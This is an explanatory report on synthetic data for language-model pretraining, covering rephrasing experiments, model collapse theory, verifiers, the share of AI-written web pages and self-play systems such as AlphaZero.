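The process starts with human-written documents, usually web pages that have passed a quality filter. A program adds an instruction to each page, such as a request to turn it into a tutorial, and sends both to a model called the generator, which writes a new version. Another program removes broken or repetitive outputs, and the developer mixes the rest with ordinary web text for pretraining. A page can go through this process many times with different instructions.

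The table shows an invented example, a cyclist's blog post and three rewritten versions.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original page | Home > Blog > Repairs. My chain kept skipping lol. 12 links should be 12 inches, mine were 12 1/8!! Shop says replace at 12 1/16. CLICK FOR DEALS |
| Encyclopaedia style | Twelve links of a new bicycle chain measure 12 inches. Wear lengthens the chain, and it needs replacing once they measure 12 1/16 inches. |
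| Question and answer | When does a bicycle chain need replacing? When twelve links, which measure 12 inches on a new chain, measure 12 1/16 inches. |
| Mathematics problem | Twelve links of a chain measured 12 inches when new and now measure 12 1/8 inches. By what percentage has the chain lengthened? The increase is 0.125 inches, and 0.125 ÷ 12 is about 1%. |

The new versions contain no new measurements. They leave out the clutter, and the mathematics problem shows a calculation that readers of the blog post could have done themselves.

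### Where the facts come from

The term "synthetic data" covers several methods that differ in where the facts come from. In rephrasing, the facts come from a human document, and the generator mainly supplies the wording.

In distillation, a stronger model supplies the facts too. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, wrote the textbooks, blog posts and stories in the public dataset Cosmopedia. Yang, Zhang and colleagues write in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2026) that a smaller model can learn a lot from such text, but that the gains soon level off as it approaches the stronger model's ability. Distillation helps a developer catch up with the leaders, but the leaders have no stronger model to learn from.

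A model can also extend its own training set by writing new documents based on text it has already learned from. This case matters most to whether data will run out, because it requires neither more human text nor a better model.

It can be hard to tell which of these is happening. The encyclopaedia version above states that wear lengthens a chain, which the blog post only implies. A generator trained on other text about bicycles can add such details, so an experiment on rephrasing may include some distillation.

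### How much synthetic text developers use

Synthetic text makes up a large part of some recent training sets. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17T tokens from a 20T-token mixture. The company DatologyAI generated more than 8T synthetic tokens for this mixture: about 6.5T of rephrased web text, 1T in languages other than English and 0.8T of code. The report does not give the synthetic share of the final run, but it was about 40% if the mixture contained all of the generated text once.

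*K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, is the newest comparable disclosure. Its roughly 10T synthetic tokens would be about 45% of the 22T-token corpus behind four of its models. They include worked mathematics and reasoning about code, planning and games, as well as rewritten pages. Microsoft reported an even higher share for Phi-4 in December 2024, with 40% synthetic text and another 15% rewritten web pages, but it used no synthetic text to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1 eighteen months later.

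Companies with the strongest models disclose less. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-5, Grok and Kimi K2 among the models whose developers have reported using rephrasing or benefiting from it, but gives no amounts.

### Better form or new content?

Maini and colleagues at DatologyAI developed a rephrasing method called BeyondWeb. To find out why rephrasing helps, they trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. Half of each model's tokens came from good web text, and they varied the other half. The table gives the average score on 14 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

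| Other half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same good web text again | 45.5% |
| Fresh low-quality web text | 45.6% |
| Fresh good web text | 46.2% |
| Continuations of the web text by a model | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the web text | 46.7% |
| Textbook-style text from Cosmopedia | 47.1% |
| Rephrased low-quality web text | 48.6% |
| Rephrased versions of the same good web text | 49.2% |
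| BeyondWeb's more varied rewriting | 50.4% |

Fresh human text of the same quality raised the score by 0.7 points compared with a second pass over the old text. Rewriting the old text raised it by 3.7 points without adding any source material. Low-quality pages were nearly useless before rewriting but added about 3 points once a model had rewritten them. Most of the benefit therefore came from better form. Greater density explains some of this benefit, since even plain summaries raised the score by 1.2 points.

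The continuations are the clearest case of new content, because the generator had to invent what came next. They did as well as fresh human text. But the generator, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and the researchers warn that it may have added knowledge from that training, which would be distillation.

The experiment is a better test of whether rewriting improves text than of whether it can replace missing text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text a second time does little harm, so a shortage of text was barely limiting these models.

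DatologyAI's best-known figure is less informative than the controlled comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture with 40% BeyondWeb text needed only 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a public web dataset. But RedPajama is only lightly filtered, while BeyondWeb started from selected pages of a better dataset, so some of the 7.7-fold reduction in tokens came from choosing good pages. The reduction was 2.7-fold compared with an NVIDIA dataset of rephrased text. DatologyAI also sells data curation, which is another reason to give the controlled comparisons more weight.

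A later study from Hugging Face, the University of Sheffield and Japan's National Institute of Informatics shows how much the form of the rewritten text matters. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated more than a trillion tokens and compared 12 rewriting instructions. For each instruction, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half good web text. The web text alone averaged 11.8 on 12 tests. Adding a Wikipedia-style paraphrase raised the score to 13.1, frequently asked questions to 14.5, tables to 14.8 and mathematics problems to 15.3. Plain paraphrasing thus improved on its source but did worse than DCLM, another public web dataset, which scored 13.8 without any synthetic text.

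Some of these gains come from making the training text look more like the tests. Rewriting pages as tables, each with a question and answer, raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test with questions about short passages, by 18.7 points compared with DCLM. That alone would add about 1.6 points to an average of 12 tests. The same format lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how descriptions of everyday situations continue. Niklaus and colleagues recognise the problem and distinguish better training data from a closer match to the tests' format. Question-like text may still be useful, since people ask chatbots questions, but a higher test score doesn't prove that the model knows more.

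### Why human text stays in the mixture

Test scores are only one way to judge synthetic text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) measured their models' loss on human text from 14 varied sources and Wikipedia. They trained more than 1,000 models at Meta, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of ordinary web text, two kinds of rephrased text, textbooks written by a model, and mixtures of these.

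Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But in larger runs, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone, and did so 5 to 10 times faster. The web text was unfiltered, so a developer with carefully filtered pages should expect a smaller improvement.

Mixtures probably do better partly because they cover more of the language. Kang and colleagues found that rephrased text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text, and that models did badly on words they had rarely seen in training. But models trained on mixtures also did better than models trained on web text alone, which had the widest vocabulary and matched the test documents most closely. Good training text seems to need both the variety of web text and the clarity of rephrased text.

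In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60% to 80% synthetic text, perhaps because they measured test scores instead of loss on human writing. Rewriting pages in the style of test questions can raise test scores without reducing that loss much.

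The Hugging Face experiments also support keeping some human text. A model trained only on synthetic tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 for the mixture. For mathematics problems, the difference was only 0.1 points. The synthetic-only models fell behind mainly on tests of everyday language and common sense, which human text covers well without being designed to.

*It's All Training* (2026) makes the opposite case. It describes SYNTH, an entirely synthetic training set generated starting from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH could answer questions straight after pretraining. The same model trained on web text gave no valid answers at that stage and remained more than ten points behind even after further training. Yet in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, SYNTH scored 10.0, well below DCLM's 13.8. These results may not conflict, because SYNTH,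 unlike web text, teaches a model to answer questions from the start. SYNTH also contains about 80 billion tokens, or 1.6 million per article, so much of its content must come from what the generating models had already learned or repeat the same material in other words.

### How good the generator has to be

Larger generators usually don't produce much better training text, which suggests that the gains don't come mainly from the generator's knowledge. Maini and colleagues got a score of 47.3% with text from a generator with 1 billion parameters, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion. They also compared generators from four families, and the one with the lowest test scores of its own produced the best training text.

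Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using a generator with more than 1 billion parameters to rewrite text. Text from the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 gave a score of 15.3, compared with 13.8 for the 270-million version and 14.8 for the 27-billion version. The pattern changed little when they trained a larger model on the text, but one long instruction, which asked the generator to plan before rewriting, worked better with 4 billion parameters. In tests by Kang and colleagues, a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but 70 billion brought no further improvement. The studies differ on the minimum size, but all suggest that rewriting a page takes much less knowledge than writing it from scratch.

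Variety seems to matter more than size. When Niklaus and colleagues asked models for mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000, while only 68% of the outputs from SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, had complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. In a larger sample, 76% of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same word, while SmolLM2's openings varied far more. Maini and colleagues saw a similar effect in training runs of up to a trillion tokens, where the benefit of rewriting everything as questions and answers faded but more varied rewriting kept helping.

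A small generator also makes it practical to produce large amounts of synthetic text. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on one, so a generator with 1.7 billion parameters needs about 2% as much computing to write a token as a 32-billion-parameter model needs to train on it. A generator with 70 billion parameters needs about 70%. Hugging Face used SmolLM2 to make FinePhrase, a public set of 486 billion rewritten tokens, in about 14,700 hours of processor time. REWIRE, an earlier project with a 70-billion-parameter generator, took about 24 times as much processor time to produce 400 billion tokens.

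### What rephrasing adds when text is scarce

The experiments so far mostly gave models enough human text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave their model only a tenth of what the compute-optimal rule recommends. Their method, SynPro, uses reinforcement learning to train a small generator to rewrite the human documents clearly and faithfully, in a form that the model being trained can still learn from. Whenever that model stops improving, they update the generator and have it rewrite the documents again.

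SynPro was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repeating the original documents, measured by how much fresh text would give the same score on nine tests. For models with 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, it even beat training on an equal amount of fresh human text. The method penalises facts that are not in the source, so most of the gain probably comes from presenting the same facts better. The rewritten text may also come to resemble the tests, because the reference set that guides the generator consists largely of tasks and instructions.

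The gains are smaller when researchers measure the loss on ordinary web text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* tested a model with 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens of human text. Training on 32 new versions of each document, written by Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41. Having 1.48 times as much human text would have given the same improvement. By that point, the loss had nearly stopped falling as more versions were added.

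They then joined all the versions of a document, with the original at the end, into one long document. This raised the gain to 1.64 times. Splitting the original into sections and inserting an explanation of how each section leads to the next raised it to 1.80 times. The long documents ran to many thousands of tokens, but the model could process only 4,096 at a time, so it never processed a whole one at once. The researchers attribute much of the advantage to less overfitting, which let them train for about five times as many steps.

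If gains of 1.48 to 1.80 times carried over to all the usable text on the web, and demand kept growing at its historical rate, the text would run out five to eight months later. SynPro's gain of 5.2 times would delay that by nearly two years, but the 5.2 figure depends on test scores.

Both projects used generators that had trained on far more text than the models they were helping, so the benefit could come from distilling the generator's knowledge. The megadocs paper argues that distillation is not the whole explanation, because the benefit grew when the learning model was five times larger and therefore closer to the generator. That is reasonable evidence, but a cleaner test would use a generator trained only on the same documents as the learning model.

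### A model without a stronger teacher

Yang and colleagues, at Apple and Stanford, came close to such a test. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so a model may miss the connection between, say, a research paper and a program that puts its ideas into practice. Their method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, turns these connections into new text:

1. A search program finds pairs of documents in the training set with similar content.
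2. The researchers take a model pretrained on that set and train it to write the second document of each pair from the first.
3. They give it documents from the same set, and it writes new ones related to them.
4. They train a model on the human and synthetic documents together.

The only outside help is a small Alibaba model that measures how similar two documents are. The table compares the results with those from repetition alone and from training on much more human text. All models in the same row trained on the same total number of tokens.

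| Parameters | Distinct human tokens | Total training tokens | Score with repetition | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 10 billion | 200 billion | 47.7% | 2.3 points | 5.5 points |
| 3 billion | 50 billion | 1T | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 6 billion | 50 billion | 1T | 58.3% | 1.3 points | 2.3 points |

Synthetic text delivered 42% to 58% of the gain from more human text. Yang and colleagues describe the human-text comparison as having 20 times as much distinct text, but in the two larger runs it had 482 billion tokens, less than ten times as much. Some results are noisy. The largest model gained more from synthetic text than from real text on one science test, which is unlikely to reflect a true advantage. Its predictions of unseen web text improved less than a third as much with synthetic documents as with more human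 text. These comparisons leave out the computing needed to write the synthetic documents.

Even so, this is the best evidence here that a model can get more out of its own training set. The gain probably comes from links between documents that ordinary training misses. The new claims the model added were less reliable than human ones. Fact-checking software found errors in 15% of the synthetic documents in the smallest experiment and 6.5% in the largest, compared with 1.8% of human-written ones.

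Models seem to gain less from text that was generated without a source document. Kim and colleagues had improved a single model by training it on text from others like it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* reports that such text did not improve large ensembles, whose predicted best loss was 3.32 with it and 3.31 without. The text only gave a single model some of the benefit of an ensemble. Rephrasing lowered the ensembles' best loss by at least 0.12, though again with a stronger generator.

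### Training on patterns from simple programs

Programs can also generate training data without a language model. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on artificial patterns before it trains on human text. Some of these patterns are nested brackets, which the model has to close in a permitted order. Others come from cellular automata, grids of symbols in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. The patterns contain no facts about the world, but researchers hoped they would teach general skills that also help with language, such as keeping track of something mentioned much earlier.

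An earlier study reported that training a 1.6-billion-parameter model first on 164 million tokens from cellular automata, a step called pre-pretraining, improved its perplexity on human text by 5.7%. Stern and colleagues reproduced one of the study's smaller experiments in 2026 and got a gain of 5.4%. They then changed the range of random values that the model's token representations start from. This improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0% and closed the gap between it and the model with pre-pretraining.

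For the same computing power, pre-pretraining did worse than extra passes over human text when that text was scarce. It also gave no advantage in validation loss when human text was plentiful, or when Stern and colleagues trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. Pre-pretraining did help when it was added to the full language training and the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of human text, but the benefit disappeared at 1 billion tokens. A separate study at larger scales reports better test scores but doesn't claim a lower loss on human text.

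Forgetting may be part of the problem. The models learned to predict the artificial patterns but began to lose this ability as soon as training switched to human text. Mixing the same patterns into 5% of every training batch prevented this forgetting but did not clearly make the models better at language.

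## Does training on model output add knowledge or lose it?

Rephrasing experiments suggest that one model can learn from text another model wrote. Information theory seems to allow little such learning, because processing documents can't add facts they lack. Models also got worse when researchers trained them on each other's output over many generations. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to the human text and whether anything checks the output.

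### What processing cannot add

The objection rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Suppose W is a fact about the world, X is a set of human documents that bear on it, and Y is new text that a model writes from X. If the model has no other access to W, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

I(X; W), the mutual information between X and W, measures in bits how much a reader of X can learn about W. The inequality means nobody can learn more about the fact from the new text than an ideal reader could learn from the original documents.

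Suppose a witness reports the result of a coin toss and is right 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, of the 1 bit needed to settle it. If a second person passes the report on but reverses the result 10% of the time, the new version is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. Better wording can't make the second version carry more than 0.53 bits.

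The proof starts from the fact that someone who already has X learns nothing more about W from Y. X and Y together therefore contain exactly I(X; W) of information about W. They must also contain at least as much of it as Y alone, so Y can't contain more of it than X does.

The theorem is less restrictive than it may seem. A generator has usually trained on far more text than the page it is rewriting, and all of that text counts as part of X, so distillation from a stronger model doesn't break the inequality. The limit also applies to an ideal reader, and current models are far from ideal. For example, Kim and colleagues' ensembles got much more out of the same 200 million tokens than ordinary training did.

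### A worked case of model collapse

The inequality puts a ceiling on what model output can contain. Model collapse is the opposite concern, that variety and accuracy fall with every generation. The simplest case uses a normal curve:

1. Draw n samples from the curve.
2. Fit a new curve to them, using their average as its centre and their average squared distance from that centre as its variance.
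3. Discard the samples, draw n new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat.

A sample's own average is slightly closer to its members than the true centre is, so the measured variance comes out a little too small. On average it shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) each round, and after t rounds

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000. The mean also drifts, because each round's estimate is slightly off and nothing corrects the error. After 100 rounds, it has typically moved by 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

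Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the average variance over many runs constant, but only because the variance grows very large in a few runs while it shrinks in most. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that with this correction and a fixed sample size, the variance still falls to zero with probability 1.

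A similar process affects separate items, such as words. A word that appears on average once per million words has a 37% chance of being absent from a million-word sample. If it is absent, a model that copies the sample's frequencies will never produce it, and later models trained only on that model's output can't recover it. Rare words tend to disappear first, and if the process continues long enough, only one word remains.

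The speed of the loss depends on the sample size. With a million samples instead of 100, the curve would take about a million rounds to lose the same 63% of its variance. Using larger samples in later rounds can also keep the total loss small. If the sample size grows with the square of the round number (100, then 400, then 900), the curve keeps about 98% of its variance forever. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how fast samples must grow in more general cases and finds that they must grow faster when the fitting method is biased.

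### The 2024 experiment with language models

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a paper in *Nature* in July 2024. They started with OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity on similar articles fell from 115 to 34. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the collection and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation on that dataset and used it to generate another, and so on for nine generations.

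When no original text remained in the training data, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. The ninth-generation model, given a passage about medieval church towers, wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But performance fell only slightly when every round of training included a random 10% of the original text.

The method probably exaggerated the damage. The researchers generated each block with a search that favours the most probable continuations, which would remove unusual phrasing even if the model were perfect. They tried penalising repetition, but this doubled the perplexity. They also further trained small existing models instead of pretraining any from scratch, citing the environmental impact.

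Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in a 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity rose at first, then fell back to between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's level. The models had lost a serious amount of quality but were not useless.

### Keeping the human text

Developers have no reason to delete their human text whenever they add synthetic text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared keeping the original text with replacing it. They pretrained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories totaling 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a new set of the same size. In one series of models, the new stories replaced the earlier training data, and in the other they were added to it.

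Replacing the earlier data with model output raised the loss with each generation. Adding model output to the earlier data kept the loss the same or lowered it, for every model size tested. Dataset size alone didn't explain the difference, since models trained on equally large but fully synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it is a better test of repeated training on model output than of the value of human writing.

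Accumulation worked less well for images. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces, its error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The model kept broad differences such as gender but stopped producing details such as glasses.

To explain the pattern, they analysed a simple model that predicts a number from d inputs. In each round, the current model labels n examples, random noise with variance σ² changes the labels slightly, and a new model learns from them. If each round's data replaces the last, the error after t rounds is

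σ²d / (n − d − 1) × t

If the data accumulates, the error is

σ²d / (n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

In round t, new examples make up 1/t of the dataset, so their noise moves the model 1/t as much as in the first round and adds 1/t² as much squared error. The sum of these additions never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's, assuming many more examples than inputs. The last column shows the error if people had supplied the new examples instead.

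| Rounds | Replace old data | Larger synthetic sets only | Keep all data | Add human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.001 |

Accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit but never reduces it below its starting point. In this model, a thousand rounds of synthetic data add no new information, as the data processing inequality would suggest. The same number of rounds with human data would remove nearly all of the error.

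### Why mixing can still do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar kind of model. They assumed that synthetic data has a systematic error, so a model trained on any amount of it would learn slightly wrong answers. They then let the total amount of data grow while the synthetic share stayed fixed. The ordinary sources of error disappear as the dataset grows, but an extra term remains:

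remaining error ≈ p² × g

Here p is the synthetic share, and g is the error of a model trained on unlimited synthetic data alone. More data can't remove this error unless the synthetic share falls towards zero. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove it either, unless the weighting effectively excludes nearly all of them.

Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and say that it can happen when only 1% of the data is synthetic. By their formula, though, a 1% share leaves one ten-thousandth of g, a 10% share leaves 1%, and a 50% share leaves a quarter. So "collapse" here means that improvement eventually stops, possibly at a very low error. They also found that synthetic data that differs a lot from real data can harm larger models more, although this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

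This result is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues'. They assumed a fixed amount of human data and random errors that tend to average out, and found that the error does not grow without limit. Dohmatob and colleagues assumed a growing supply of human data and a lasting bias in the synthetic data, and found that the error does not keep falling to zero. Real AI-written text probably contains both kinds of error. Random errors will tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but a factual error or overused phrase that many models share will not.

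Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, unlimited growth in error and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the same figure showed that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

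Summaries can easily obscure the differences between definitions of collapse. Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that collapse is inevitable without real data, that even a small synthetic share can cause it, and that it is generally considered irreversible. These claims come from different experiments and theories, and a developer who keeps the original text can always retrain on it.

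Keeping the original text does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) analyses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable, as pretraining aims to do. Under standard assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the human share shrinks towards zero. But the paper also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily fast despite accumulation. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that train on each other's output, and finds that collapse depends on whether each model's data comes from stable sources. In this theory, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model that generated it learned from stable sources.

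Accumulation also has a practical limit, because training on all the data takes more computation each round. A developer might instead train on a fixed-size sample of all the data so far. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied image generators trained under this policy and under full replacement. In one replacement series that started from 32,768 small photographs, the early models produced new images, but later ones mostly copied their training images. The total variance of the generated images stayed fairly stable even as they bunched into tight clusters, so measuring variance alone would have missed most of the problem. Selecting a more varied training set each round slowed the decline.

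The largest relevant tests with language models cover only one round of training on synthetic data, so they can't show what would happen if developers repeated the process for ten generations. Kang and colleagues compared their results directly with the collapse theories and found that a single round did not necessarily harm pretraining, although model-written textbooks often did.

### What a verifier adds

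Most theories of model collapse assume that developers train on unfiltered model output. In practice, developers often filter it first with a verifier, which can be a person, another model or a program. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the verifier is useful but imperfect.

They again used a model that predicts a number y from a list of inputs x. The true relationship is a set of weights θ*, which nobody knows exactly. The verifier has an approximate idea of it, a region with centre θc and radius r that contains θ*. It accepts an example if

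|y − xᵀθc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

In each round, the current model generates examples, the verifier rejects some, and the next model trains on the rest. The verifier keeps an example only if y is close enough to the value that the centre predicts. The allowed difference is larger for larger inputs, and σc leaves room for random noise.

Suppose there is only one weight and its true value is 10. A small human dataset gives an estimate of 13, and the verifier's centre is 9.5. The verifier mostly rejects examples that are too high, so each new estimate is lower than the last. The estimate passes 10 and settles at 9.5, so the error falls from 3 to 0 and then rises to 0.5.

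Yi and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Filtering can help at first because it removes random errors, but over many rounds the model converges to the centre of the verifier's knowledge, which matches the truth only if the verifier is unbiased. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not where it ends up.

Experiments with handwritten digits and news summaries provided supporting evidence. An image model trained on only 500 digits improved over 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered output, until its images looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 digits. Without the filter, the images became badly degraded and lost variety.

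The data processing inequality still holds, because the verifier is a second source of information. Each yes-or-no verdict adds at most one bit, but millions of them can add up to a lot. A model can therefore improve on its original data this way, but only by using information from the verifier.

This theorem describes a verifier with an approximate idea of the right answer, such as a person judging an essay or a stronger model grading a weaker one. It doesn't cover a proof checker, which has no preferred answer to pull a model towards and accepts any valid proof, including one no person has thought of. Yi and colleagues also distinguish their setting from reinforcement learning, where the aim is to earn a high score rather than to reproduce the pattern of real data. But a valid proof can still be trivial, so a checker alone can't identify which problems are worth solving.

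Filtering can also reduce variety. Yi and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which repeatedly selecting the outputs people preferred maximized the average score but eventually eliminated variety.

### What computation can add

Even without a verifier, processing data can add knowledge for a reader. Someone who can't factor 8,051 learns something from seeing its factors, 83 and 97, written next to it. In information theory, the factors add no information, because the number completely determines them.

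Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give a larger example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without training on any human games. The rules and the training program are short, yet the trained network stores megabytes of information about how to play well. By the usual measures of information, nearly all of this was already in the rules. Finzi and colleagues argue that these measures are misleading because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out everything that follows from the rules.

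They propose a measure for observers with limited computing power and call it epiplexity. It comes from finding the shortest description of a dataset X in two parts, a program that captures the patterns and a code for whatever the program can't predict. The program has to run within a time limit T. In symbols, the best program P* minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, |P*|. The other part, called time-bounded entropy, is the information that looks random to this observer.

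An experiment with cellular automata shows the difference. Finzi and colleagues filled rows of 64 cells with random zeros and ones and applied a simple rule 48 times. They then trained language models to predict the result from the starting row.

| Rule | What happened in training | Random content | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
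| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving with more computation | Medium | High |

The three programs are almost equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much for the model to learn. Patterns in its output move and collide in partly predictable ways, and a model without enough computing power to follow every step can learn those patterns instead. When the researchers gave a model enough computing power to work through the steps one by one, it learned the simple rule and the epiplexity dropped. A dataset's epiplexity therefore depends on the model learning from it.

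Even the order of the data can affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on chess moves followed by the final position, and another on the final position followed by the moves. The reverse order was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity, probably because the model had to work out how the pieces could have reached their squares. Both models did equally well on chess puzzles, but the one trained in reverse was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

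None of this violates the data processing inequality. Computation can reveal what follows from information a model already has, but not independent facts about the world. A model can calculate a good chess move from the rules of chess, but not who won last year's championship. Synthetic data may therefore be most useful in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where much of the difficulty lies in working out consequences, and less useful where the model lacks observations.

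High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful. Finzi and colleagues say that it measures the amount of structure, regardless of content. In Stern and colleagues' experiments, for example, models learned to predict artificial patterns, but this training brought little lasting benefit for language.

### How much of the web is now AI-written?

Developers may also train on model output by accident, because web crawls now contain a lot of it. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. A detection program found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages in the latest snapshot. The share was 35% among pages known to date from after ChatGPT's release in November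 2022.

The 35% figure is less certain for the whole web, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and these are not a random selection. However, Pew Research Center notes that a separate study using the Internet Archive found the same share among newly published websites. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and most of these flags were probably false alarms. A more accurate commercial detector from the same company agreed with it on 96% of pages.

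The share varies widely by type of website:

| Period | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Early 2024 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Early 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

These figures are shares of pages, and the share of tokens could differ. Many pages also mix human and AI writing, and an edited page may still contain new facts from a person. The figures therefore don't mean that 10% of the web is pure model output.

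The web resembles accumulation more than replacement, since most pages in the latest snapshot show no signs of AI writing and developers can still use older crawls. But information about recent events has to come from newer pages, which are the most likely to contain AI text. If Dohmatob and colleagues' formula applied to web text, training on a mixture that was 10% synthetic would produce 1% as much error as training on synthetic text alone, while a 35% share would produce 12% as much. Their theory is too simple for these figures to be forecasts, but the figures show why the mixture matters more in newer pages.

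None of these studies measured whether AI-written web pages have harmed a deployed model. The collapse experiments used small models or simplified mathematics, and Pew counted pages without training on them. Leading models have kept improving as the AI share of the web has grown, so large general harm is unlikely, but gains from better methods and more computing power could hide a smaller harm. A direct test would train two large models on the same crawl, one with the AI-written pages and one with human pages in their place, then compare them on rare subjects as well as average scores. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the loss of rare material, which average scores could easily fail to show, a more realistic danger than general collapse.

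## Can a model improve by setting and solving its own tasks?

With a good verifier, a model can learn from its own output without drifting away from the truth. In self-play, the model also produces its own opponents or problems. If self-play worked without limit, the supply of training data would depend on computing power rather than on how much people write.

### Games and formal proofs

The clearest success is DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), which started with random moves and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search program used these suggestions to look several moves ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict who won, which made the next search stronger.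 In chess, AlphaZero played about 44 million games in nine hours and overtook Stockfish, then a leading program, after about four hours.

The rules of chess are a perfect verifier, so AlphaZero never learned from a false result. It played against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong and the games got harder as it improved. It could generate as much useful data as DeepMind's computing power allowed.

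A proof checker can similarly test every step of mathematics written in a formal language such as Lean. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with the checker, according to David Silver and Richard Sutton's 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

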